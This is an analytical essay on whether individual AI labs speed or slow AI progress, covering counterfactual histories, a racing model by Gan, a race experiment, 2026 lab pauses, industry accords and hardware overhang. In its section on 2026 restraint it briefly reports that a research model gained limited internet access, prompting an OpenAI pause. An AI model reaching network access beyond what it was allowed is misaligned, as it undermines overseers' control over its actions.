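Both changes help more as compute grows, which supports the sceptics' claim about hardware. But the paper's results weaken their claim about the wider research community, because two discoveries produced most of the improvement, and both came from labs that Google owned. The second discovery also shows that a lab can unexpectedly make others less efficient. OpenAI's paper encouraged companies to build large models, but for two years it also led them to waste some of their compute.

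It is uncertain whether other people would soon have found something like the transformer. It relied on attention, a technique that a Montreal group had published in 2014, and researchers have since built quite different designs that nearly match the transformer at small sizes. The paper's analysis covers pretraining, so it leaves out the gains from reasoning models. The newer measurements also don't establish how much depends on scale. In their 2025 work on benchmarks, Ho and colleagues thought efficiency might improve faster for training runs of 10^25 operations than for runs of 10^21, but they had too little data to check.

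### When there are only a few labs

The main reply to the sceptics is that a lab's replaceability depends on how many other labs could do the same work. Suppose several labs work on a problem independently, and each has a constant monthly chance of success that would give it an average solution time of three years alone. The average wait for the first solution is then three years divided by the number of labs.

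| Labs working on the problem | Average wait | Wait with one lab fewer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 months | 4 months | 12 days |
| 5 | 7.2 months | 9 months | 1.8 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 18 months | 36 months | 18 months |

Losing one lab out of two delays progress 45 times as much as losing one out of ten. So even if OpenAI or Anthropic could vanish today with little effect on when advances arrive, the same might not have been true of OpenAI between 2015 and 2020.

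How much one lab matters depends largely on the problem. Hundreds of groups were working on image recognition in 2018, and no single lab was essential. But very few were prepared to train ever larger general-purpose language models. OpenAI may have had only one or two serious competitors in that work, or none, so the bottom of the table is the better guide. In his remark about DeepMind's flimsy monopoly, Christiano claims that more competitors would soon have appeared, but the table can't show whether he is right.

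### Founding a lab

A lab's founding may matter more than anything it does later, because few other labs exist at that point. One writer on LessWrong thinks Anthropic now shortens timelines only a little, mainly by putting pressure on OpenAI, but that its founding and Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI probably shortened them significantly.

New labs also lead to more new labs. Elon Musk and Sam Altman set up OpenAI in 2015 largely because they didn't want Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, to control advanced AI. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. So without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic might well never have existed.

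In early 2023 several people on LessWrong argued about how much sooner AGI would arrive because of this chain of events. The question interested them because the AI safety community had helped start the chain when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, one of their first investors. One participant thought the community's influence had brought AGI forward by about five years on average. Another gave only about a 3% chance that it had brought AGI forward by more than ten years.

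A third participant argued that the three labs had brought forward the start of serious work on AGI much more than its success. Gamers would have kept paying for better graphics chips, which also suit neural networks. As the chips got cheaper, more people could have afforded to try large models, until someone's results impressed an investor. This participant thought that even if the labs had given the field a ten-year head start, a world without them would have reached AGI less than four years later. Someone else pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever and Demis Hassabis would all have worked on AI anyway.

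A rough calculation shows why the estimates differ so much. Training GPT-3 cost about $5 million, according to outside estimates. If no company had been willing to risk that sum, but a university group could have raised $156,000, the cost would have had to fall 32-fold. With hardware prices halving every two years, that would take ten years from better hardware alone. If better algorithms also halved the compute needed every eight months, the cost would halve twice a year and the delay would be two and a half years. But some of that algorithmic progress came from the labs missing from this scenario, so the delay would be somewhere between the two. Five years is a reasonable guess for GPT-3, though the delay to AGI would be shorter if the latecomers could catch up quickly.

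### Imagining AI without the labs

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined a world in which nobody founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and nobody took AGI seriously outside science fiction. In this scenario, Google Brain, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs do most of the research. Neural networks still beat other methods at image recognition, but the rush to buy chips comes years later than it did in reality. The transformer still emerges from work on machine translation. Companies use reinforcement learning to route traffic and run advertising auctions, but no one televises it playing Go.

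In the imagined world without the three labs, the first large language models appear as dull cloud services, and most people learn about them only in 2025, when the models take over back-office work. Hobbyists are the first to notice that much bigger training runs bring much better results, and the large companies quietly adopt the idea. By then hardware has improved so much that training a model the size of GPT-4 costs a few million dollars, compared with more than a hundred million for the real one. In 2027 companies spend billions on training, and AI has roughly caught up with real-world forecasts of fast progress. The writer concludes that without the three labs, progress would have been slower at first and more sudden later, with less attention to safety.

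The writer says that none of this is evidence. The scenario does counter the assumption that a world without these labs would have had more time, because it describes a plausible course of events in which that world has no more time. But it can't show that this course was likely, and another writer could make AGI arrive in 2045 without contradicting any known fact.

Such a story is most useful for showing what the writer has to invent. This one requires a huge supply of advanced chips in 2027, but AI companies haven't spent the previous decade paying for chip factories. The writer therefore invents a deal in which ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the essential machines, licenses its technology to Intel, Nvidia and others during the pandemic. Without that deal, the late starters would have good chip designs but too few factories to make them. The argument from fundamentals therefore has a gap,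 because demand from AI labs helped create the chip supply that was supposed to make the labs unnecessary.

The story also removes three labs at once, not just one. In the earlier example with five labs, losing one delays a discovery by 1.8 months. Losing three delays it by 10.8 months, twice the total of three separate losses, because each lab was partly a substitute for the others. Someone can therefore consistently believe that the three labs together brought AGI forward by years and that any one of them alone changed little.

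### Could another lab slow progress down?

Most writers on both sides assume that an extra lab speeds up AI progress, if it has any effect. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned this and asked for evidence that Anthropic's existence had brought OpenAI more funding. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of capital, and competing labs divide the available capital between them and push down prices. Investors may also invest less if they no longer expect one company to dominate the market.

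The commenter's example was Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, where researchers invented the transistor in 1947. The commenter didn't claim to know whether the government would have sped up information technology by breaking up the monopoly sooner, or destroyed the laboratory that was producing the advances.

To estimate the effect of splitting compute, suppose five equal labs share a fixed world supply of AI chips, and one closes. The other four each get 25% more. At the growth rates used earlier, effective compute rises 24-fold a year, so the closure would bring the frontier forward by about 26 days, less whatever the fifth lab's discoveries would have contributed. Splitting talent has a similar effect when labs keep their results secret, because they duplicate each other's work.

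The total supply of chips and investment probably isn't fixed. A chip factory takes years to build, so for a year or two one lab's purchases partly reduce what other labs can buy. Over a longer period, strong demand from several rich customers gives manufacturers a reason to expand. Competition for investors works similarly, and the extra money that flowed into generative AI in 2023 went to many companies. An additional lab is therefore most likely to slow the others soon after it starts buying chips, and to speed them up later.

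Bell's history offers some support to both sides. In 1956 the company settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents without charge. The economist Martin Watzinger and three colleagues found in 2020 that this led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only in industries outside telecommunications, where Bell could no longer keep competitors out. The monopoly had paid for the discoveries and then limited what other people did with them. Google has probably been the nearest equivalent in AI. Its advertising profits paid for the transformer and for most of DeepMind's research, but the company kept its chatbot from the public until a much smaller company released one.

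## Whether rivals slow down when one lab does

If a leading lab stops work for six months and its closest rival is two months behind, the rival catches up after two months and then moves ahead. A lab acting alone can therefore delay a capability's first appearance by no more than its lead, unless its pause also slows the other labs. Leads are short, and Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei thinks the top American companies are often only a few months apart.

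A pause slows rivals automatically if they depended on the lab's findings. In the earlier example, three labs that share everything each use three findings a month, so if one stopped, the other two would each lose a third of their findings. They would lose none if the labs shared nothing. Any further slowdown has to be the rivals' choice, and the four positions lead to different predictions about whether they will make it. People who stress norms expect some imitation of a careful leader. If launches drive the race, rivals should feel less pressure when a competitor has nothing new to sell. Sceptics expect the rivals to carry on and pick up the paused lab's customers.

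Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by not holding back, whatever the others do. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter (reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to help develop tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier.

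### A model of three racing labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the dilemma by modeling a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The model has three equal labs, each with its own chips and computing power that doubles every six months.

A lab divides its compute among customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. Safety gets a fixed 5%. The lab chooses the share for capability research, *x*, at the start and keeps to it, and customers get the rest. With *x* in percent, the takeoff period lasts

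12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/*x*)) months.

At *x* = 50, this gives 18 months. A lab that halves its research share to 25% takes 22.1 months, only 23% longer. The delay is small because research has diminishing returns in the model, so half the compute still gives 71% of the speed, and because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

In Gan's model, labs have a reason to slow down because a catastrophe at any one of the three labs wipes out the value of all of them. The danger grows with a model's capability and with the speed of improvement, and it falls as safety researchers learn more. Delay gives researchers more time to learn, but it also means more months of living with dangerous systems. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of the extra learning outweighs the risk from those extra months.

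The labs have a reason to hurry because one of them will win a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three labs were level.

Gan then asks how much another month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. He measures danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of danger over the whole period. If one rule sets the same research share for every lab, the prize gives them no reason to hurry, because no lab gains ground on another. A month's delay then costs the industry only the interest on its future profits, so a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 covers the same lost interest, 0.5 arises because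 the lab bears only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, and 7.5 makes up for its worse odds in the contest.

If the labs all follow the common rule that is best for them, they put 0.06% of their compute into capability research and take 69 months, instead of the 18 they take when each chooses separately. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. If the prize went to a lab at random, labs choosing separately would take 55 months, so competition for the prize accounts for most of the difference.

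A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt. The labs still arrive after 69 months only because their compute has grown almost 3,000-fold by then. Funders seem unlikely to keep paying for that growth while models barely improve, so 69 months may be too low.

### One lab holds back

Gan also works out what happens when one lab restrains itself and the other two adjust. The arrival times in the table follow from the formula above.

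| Restrained lab's research share | Its own arrival | Rivals' research share | Rivals' arrival | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three did the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 18 months | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 28 months | 46% | 18.5 months | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 33 months | 44% | 18.7 months | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 69 months | 35% | 20.1 months | 57% | 6% |

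In the last row, one lab delays itself by more than four years and the frontier by two months. The chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, but it would fall by about 14 even if the rivals changed nothing, because that lab no longer adds its own share of the danger.

When rivals slow down in response to one lab's restraint, they do so because they are now more likely to win. A lab with a good chance of the prize has more to lose from a catastrophe and fewer rivals whose chances it could take. This effect depends on the size of the prize. Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times what each lab would have without it, and at exactly that ratio rivals don't respond if one lab shows a little restraint. They would slow a little if the prize were bigger. They would speed up if it were smaller, because removing one competitor turns a three-way contest into something closer to an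 even two-way contest, where a small lead matters most.

The model can also be used to compare a lab that holds back with one that never existed. In Gan's main version, two racing labs take 27.7 months and four take 14.6, so an extra competitor matters a lot. But that version assumes the industry's total danger at any given speed is the same however many labs there are, so each lab bears half of the danger it creates when there are two labs, compared with a third when there are three. If each lab adds its own fixed amount of danger, two labs would take about 20 months, close to the result when a third lab exists but stops competing.

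### What Gan assumed

Two of the model's inputs, the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe, come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal by a group of forecasters. Gan also assumed that racing labs devote half their compute to capability research, and fitted the value of a head start so that the labs would choose that share. He assumed the size of the prize, an interest rate of 3% a year and the growth of compute as well. The 69 months and the rivals' responses are the model's results.

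Some of the results hold up when the inputs change. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the best common rule uses 0.72% of compute for research, which works out to about 48 months. But if the chance is below about 12%, the labs would put more than half their compute into research even without a prize, so Gan's explanation of the race no longer works. He notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, though the questions were about the future in general, not an all-out race. A rival's willingness to slow down therefore depends heavily on how dangerous its leaders think the work is.

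The model's most serious limitation in showing whether rivals follow is that each lab sets its speed only once. A lab can't slow down, watch what the others do and speed up again if they don't follow, although this is how people usually hope restraint will spread. Gan accepts that letting labs respond over time could change the results.

### What happens if labs share everything

Sharing findings speeds up the field if every lab keeps working as hard as before, as the earlier example of three labs showed. Gan finds that sharing would also give the labs less reason to work so hard. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, so none could win the prize by being faster. Each lab's research would also advance the one frontier they all share, so no lab could create danger at its own frontier while bearing only a third of that danger. In the model, the labs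 then slow down and take 69 months, the same as under a common rule.

This depends on complete and immediate publication. A lab that publishes three months late has a three-month head start, so labs would still be competing to some extent. Labs can also keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever those labs do publish. Labs that didn't fear a catastrophe would have no reason to slow down even without a contest. The history described earlier fits these objections, since AI research was most open when few people in the field worried about disaster, and openness then helped it move faster.

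### An older model

"Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known earlier model. In it, teams of differing ability choose how careful to be. Being more careful lowers a team's chance of finishing first, and the winner's carefulness determines whether its AI is safe. When the teams know one another's abilities, the leader is as careful as it can be while still finishing first. The model doesn't include time, so it can't be used to estimate a delay in months, but it implies that a lab with a comfortable lead has a reason to hold back even if no rival does.

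Armstrong and his co-authors also found that knowing more about one another's progress can make teams take more risks. This is a problem for people who want labs to prove to one another that they have slowed down, because a rival can use the same evidence to see how close it is to taking the lead. The problem doesn't arise in Gan's model, where the labs are identical and know it.

### An experiment with 172 pairs

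In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han reported how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 338 of them, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round. Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, each company chose either Safe development, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it forward 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff.

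The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone further won 100 units of the experiment's currency. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, and the risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group.

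The experimenters' two main preregistered predictions both failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as people facing 60% (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations). Participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict what they chose either.

The strongest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that people responded to their opponents. If a participant had just played Safe and the race stood at its average position, their odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. Someone who would choose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would choose it about two-thirds of the time after an Unsafe one. So a careful move tended to bring a careful reply, which is more encouraging than the tiny responses in Gan's model.

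Part of the effect may be coincidence, since two people who both happened to prefer Unsafe would seem to be copying each other. In the experimenters' preplanned analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, an opponent's Unsafe move raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by only about a third, and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Being a step ahead cut the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter, but only when both players had just played Safe, and only in the version of the analysis that also accounted for first-round choices. After playing Unsafe themselves, participants who were ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

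The experiment also can't separate speed from safety, because Unsafe was always the faster choice. Players couldn't be slow and careless, or spend heavily on safety and still keep up. The risk fell only on the player who took it, while the usual fear about AI is that one lab's accident would harm everyone. At most, the result suggests that people sometimes hold back after seeing a rival do so, but labs usually can't see a rival's last move.

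### Restraint in 2026

Two leading labs held back parts of their work in the second half of 2026. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. In a November 30 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

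On the same day as that statement, Anthropic announced its own delay of at least six weeks, moving the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. It did so to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its aims match what people intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, Mathur reports. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Safety and security researchers could use the model as soon as Anthropic had cleared it for internal use.

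Rivals kept releasing models throughout OpenAI's pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after the pause began, and two more models on November 9, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a news article hostile to Amodei's plans.

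These dates don't show whether anyone slowed down, because a model released in September finished training earlier. The start dates of training runs and the amount of compute going into research would be useful evidence, but labs keep both secret. OpenAI complained in its statement that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards.

Outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's delay either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date in November, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough for training to begin. Tech Trenches does accept that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month on October 26, in the filing for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The company also warned investors in that filing that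 safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

Older cases show no sign that rivals slowed down too. Anthropic held back its first version of Claude in 2022, for roughly six months according to Amodei in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a Council on Foreign Relations event. OpenAI responded by hurrying ChatGPT out, which was close to the worst possible response, but its staff had heard only rumours of a chatbot and probably not the reasons for holding it back. In 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public from February to June. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result, according to Tech Trenches. Delaying a release doesn't stop a lab from using the model in its own research, so rivals had little reason to see it as a slowdown.

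### Why six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project modelled how long Anthropic's training delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

This is mainly because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff and agents keep finding better methods, and the training run that starts in January can use whatever they have found since November. The company can also use the idle chips for experiments or for further training of existing models, which has produced much of the progress of recent years.

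Anthropic loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. Suppose the model would speed up their work by 7%. Going without it for 42 days would set them back 2.9 days of research at the old pace, which would take 2.7 days to make up once the model arrived. The 7% is invented, but the example shows how a delay of weeks can set research back by only days. If the model doubled the speed of research, the same delay would set it back three weeks, so pauses of this kind should become more effective as AI does more of the work.

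Lifland expects the 14-day wait to matter more than the pretraining delay if it lasts throughout takeoff, though it looks like the smaller concession. In the group's model, the wait delays AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. The wait applies to every new model, so research always relies on slightly older models, whereas the pretraining delay happens only once.

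Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, generously assuming that the requirement began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. All these estimates are medians of very wide distributions.

An exemption for safety work makes the wait easier for a lab to evade. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety, and much of that research could also make models more capable. RLHF, for example, began as a safety project and later helped make ChatGPT a product.

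### The accord and OpenAI's proposed limits

AI companies acted jointly sooner than many people expected, but their agreement didn't cover the pace of development. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord requires each company to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an external auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties.

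Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. It could even make the race faster. If the audits led every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, labs in the model would raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, because speed would be less dangerous. By Gan's formula, the takeoff period would shrink from 18 months to about 16. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, from 75% to about 54%.

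That prediction depends on a simplification in Gan's model, where customers are worth nothing to the labs, so a lab can take compute away from them without losing anything. Real labs need the revenue. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who notes that labs recover much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. Labs are therefore less likely to suddenly move compute from customers to research than in the model. They also have a reason to resist any slowdown that affects their releases, even if they expect no grand prize at the end.

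In its November statement, OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, which they could raise as safety methods improved. To pass each threshold, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with people's ability to monitor what its models are doing. OpenAI argued that shared standards would stop more cautious labs from falling behind.

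If the limits bound every lab, they would work like Gan's common rule, since no lab could win the contest by passing a threshold early. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. This is a weak point, because a lab that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with o1. The limits would therefore depend heavily on the other tests.

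### Can a costly delay lead to common limits?

People who defend slowing down first can accept that a lone delay does little directly, but argue that it shows other labs and governments that slowing down is possible, which makes a joint limit or a law more likely. Karnofsky has found that regulators prefer to require what companies already do, which supports this argument. Lifland also sees value in Anthropic's 14-day wait as practice for a longer one.

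A legal waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months on Lifland's estimate, while the pretraining delay directly gains two or three days. If the pretraining delay made such a law just four percentage points more likely, the expected gain from that would be about another two or three days. Nobody has good evidence on whether the actual increase is closer to zero or ten points.

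Anthropic itself has argued that a pause by one lab achieves little. Stephen Downes, in a commentary on Amodei's September essay, reports the company's view that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider public deliberation that is missing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that, for a pause to last, Anthropic says the leading labs must take part and be able to show credibly that they have slowed. The November delay meets neither condition. Discussing earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler similarly told Fortune (2026) that the field needs predictable, verifiable pacing rather than case-by-case decisions.

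It is also unclear how much the delay cost Anthropic. A sacrifice shows that a company is serious only if others can see that it hurts. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway, and its latest products had already shipped. Tech Trenches concludes that investors didn't treat the six-week delay as a cost. But if slowing down costs little, rivals have less to fear from copying it. The case for going first may be stronger if other companies can see that they could afford a similar delay than if the delay badly damages the company making it.

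Some opponents object for reasons other than cost. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules aimed only at frontier labs would let those labs write them and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker. Antitrust law is another obstacle to coordination. Amodei said in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support because they are legally difficult, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

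Events in 2026 give the reply some support. Within three weeks of Amodei's September essay, OpenAI had promised access for outside evaluators and six companies had signed the accord. By the end of November, OpenAI was proposing limits on capability. A year earlier, no leading lab was offering anything like this. But the Hugging Face break-in and the employees' letter came before the essay, so it is hard to know how much Anthropic's example added. The companies have agreed most readily to audits, which do not limit how fast they develop AI.

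A law that slowed every American lab would still leave Chinese rivals free to continue, the same problem a lone lab faces. Amodei puts Chinese models six to twelve months behind American ones, so an American slowdown longer than that would delay the first arrival of a capability only if Chinese labs slowed too or had depended on American work. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slowdown and therefore probably requires an agreement with China. In September neither government seemed interested. Alberto recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

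## Whether time gained or lost early still counts later

Suppose every lab in America and China stopped AI research for a year. Chip makers would keep making chips, so the labs would restart with more computing power than they had when they stopped, and they might quickly make up part of the lost year. A head start can shrink for the same reason, since if the field moves ahead early, researchers may end up waiting for the same chips. So a lab can noticeably change the pace of AI this year and still have little effect on when the most powerful systems arrive.

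### The hardware overhang argument

People usually make this argument about pauses. Jeffrey Heninger, in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023), describes a scenario in which governments ban progress in AI capabilities worldwide for five years, then lift the ban completely. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so when it ends, labs can train models with far more compute than before. Capability then rises extremely fast, perhaps in a single jump, until it returns to its old trend. Society has very little time to adjust to each new level of AI.

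The same reasoning supports moving fast. If labs always build the best AI that the available chips allow, no stock of unused computing power builds up. Later progress then depends on how fast manufacturers can make more chips, which makes it slower and less sudden. On this view, early progress makes weak systems arrive much sooner but the most powerful ones only slightly sooner.

The growth rates used earlier, fourfold a year for compute and sixfold for methods, give a rough idea of how much a field could recover after the five-year ban. If companies kept buying chips as they would have without the ban, labs would have about a thousand times as much compute at the end. That is equivalent to 2.2 years of ordinary progress, but nobody would have improved the methods, so the ban would still delay AI by 2.8 years. Investors are unlikely to keep paying for chips that nobody is allowed to use,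 though. If labs' budgets stayed the same and the price of computing halved every two years, the extra compute would be equivalent to only about six and a half months of progress, and the ban would delay AI by almost four and a half years.

Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, compares two simple models of what happens when a pause ends. In one, labs immediately catch up with an underlying curve, and in the other, they resume at the old rate and never make up the lost time. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where. One obstacle to catching up is that labs learn from practice, so a training run of 10^28 operations would go better if the lab had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. He adds that an overhang causes a jump only if the restriction ends suddenly or labs find a way round it. If the limit rose gradually, labs could use the extra compute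 in stages.

Heninger looked for overhangs in other technologies and concluded there were none. That is weak evidence against the argument, because a good comparison would need a technology whose main input kept growing while work on it stopped, and Stein-Perlman doubts that one exists. AI's own past may be the nearest case. Before 2012, few researchers trained large neural networks, while computer gamers paid for better and better graphics chips. In 2012, a network trained on two of these chips won an important image recognition contest. OpenAI later estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold over the next six years or so, far faster than chips improved.

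Another kind of overhang exists even without a pause. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. One reader of Stein-Perlman's post estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run it on about eight, so the training chips could run about 1,250 copies. Early progress doesn't remove this surplus, so whoever first trains a human-level system can probably run many copies at once.

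### What Christiano concluded in 2022

According to Paul Christiano, avoiding an overhang was a common reason for moving fast in OpenAI's early days. In 2022 he judged that OpenAI had in fact reduced the overhang by speeding up progress, because labs would develop advanced AI while computing was more expensive, which would slow the later stages. He guessed that this did more good than all the extra safety research people would have done if AI had been moving more slowly five years earlier.

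A reader asked how he could believe this and still call the argument for speed wrong. Christiano replied that he was comparing one benefit with one cost, and that other costs were even larger, such as the AI safety community having less time to grow. He suspected that the argument had spread at OpenAI partly because it suited people who already wanted to build AI. The comparison also set a low bar, because few people worked on AI safety in 2017 and Christiano thought it reasonable to believe that they had made very little progress over the previous decade.

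### Chips follow demand

The overhang argument assumes that the supply of computing power grows whatever AI labs do. Gan's model assumes this too, which is partly why a lab in it can halve its research and take only 23% longer. But successful AI products earn money for more chips and attract investors and engineers. Stein-Perlman lists these effects, along with data from users and AI tools that speed up research. He concludes that on balance they speed up progress, which makes it even harder for labs to catch up after a pause. By the same logic, an early advance is less likely to fade, because it increases the supply of chips that later models need.

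An advance uses up spare hardware at first and increases the supply later, because chip factories take years to build. The six years from GPT-3 to the end of 2026 were long enough for both effects. OpenAI probably used up some spare hardware in 2020, but the spending boom after ChatGPT is hard to reconcile with the idea that early progress slows later growth. Christiano made his judgement before most of that spending.

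*Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates the claim that a pause does harm from the claim that it helps less than people expect. In the example of the five-year ban, the overhang only reduced the delay, which supports only the second claim. To show that the ban did harm, its opponents would also have to show that the sudden catch-up was dangerous enough to outweigh the benefit of nearly three extra years.

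### The same three months, three years later

Suppose AI would reach some dangerous level in three years at a steady pace, and a breakthrough today puts the whole field three months ahead. If the supply of chips doesn't respond, the field soon runs short of compute and loses, say, half of its remaining lead every year, which leaves about 11 days after three years. If manufacturers respond to the earlier demand by expanding three months earlier, the field keeps the whole lead.

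The lead grows if the excitement also brings in money for chips that nobody would otherwise have built. Suppose these chips make progress 5% faster from the second year on. After 12 months the field has made 15 months' progress. It then makes the remaining 21 months' progress in 20 months, so AI reaches the dangerous level four months early.

Suppose AI also helps with research, so that the pace rises steadily with capability and has doubled by the time AI reaches the dangerous level. Without the breakthrough, AI would reach that level in 25 months instead of 36. The table shows how much sooner it would get there with the breakthrough.

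| Supply of chips | Research at a steady pace | AI gradually doubles the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't respond, so the lead halves each year | 11 days | 22 days |
| Expands three months earlier | 3 months | 3 months |
| Also grows, adding 5% to the pace after a year | 4 months | 3.5 months |

AI's help with research doesn't by itself lengthen a three-month lead, because the field passes every stage three months sooner. But the lead in capability grows. Once the pace has doubled, a three-month lead equals nearly six months of progress at today's pace, which matters a great deal to a lab with a rival close behind. AI's help also leaves less time for a lead to fade or for new investment to add to it, so the top row rises and the bottom row falls. Rivals' own discoveries would reduce the figures in every row.

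A delay can also grow if labs repeat it. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much Amodei's waiting periods for new models would delay superintelligence. A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, so each delay is more than twice as long as the wait. Both are still far shorter than the year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing would gain.

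### Why late months may be worth more

The arithmetic so far counts every month equally. In *How to think about slowing AI*, written for a 2023 debate about pausing AI, Stein-Perlman distinguishes the total time before "critical systems" from "crunch time", the period shortly before labs deploy them. A critical system is one that could cause an existential catastrophe if it had the wrong aims, or could take decisive action to prevent one.

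He values extra crunch time most, because safety researchers can then study models that closely resemble the dangerous ones and show the public what those models can do. A lab with more time is also more likely to do the extra work of making a critical system safe. *Slowing AI* adds that governments would have more time to respond, which he expects to help overall, though not in every case.

If months have unequal value, a pause can add time and still do harm. Suppose a six-month pause delays critical systems by only three months, because labs partly catch up, and this faster progress shortens crunch time from twelve months to ten. The world gains five ordinary months but loses two months of crunch time. The pause then does harm if a month of crunch time is worth more than two and a half ordinary months. Opponents of a pause need this further claim, but nobody has measured the ratio.

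Stein-Perlman also thinks labs can use a lead to slow down only once. If the leading labs all slow down years too early, others catch up, and the leaders can't slow down again during crunch time without losing control of the frontier. So in 2023 he thought a joint slowdown at that point would be bad, but one during crunch time would be great. He expected to recognise crunch time about a year in advance.

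Several readers disagreed. One thought crunch time had already begun with GPT-4 and asked which warning signs were still missing. That reader also doubted that research would become much more productive near the end, since researchers studying how models work internally were still using models no larger than GPT-2. Another argued that if a leading lab shut itself down over safety, the political effects could far outweigh the direct delay, so it was a mistake to treat the lab's lead as its only resource.

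### Warning time

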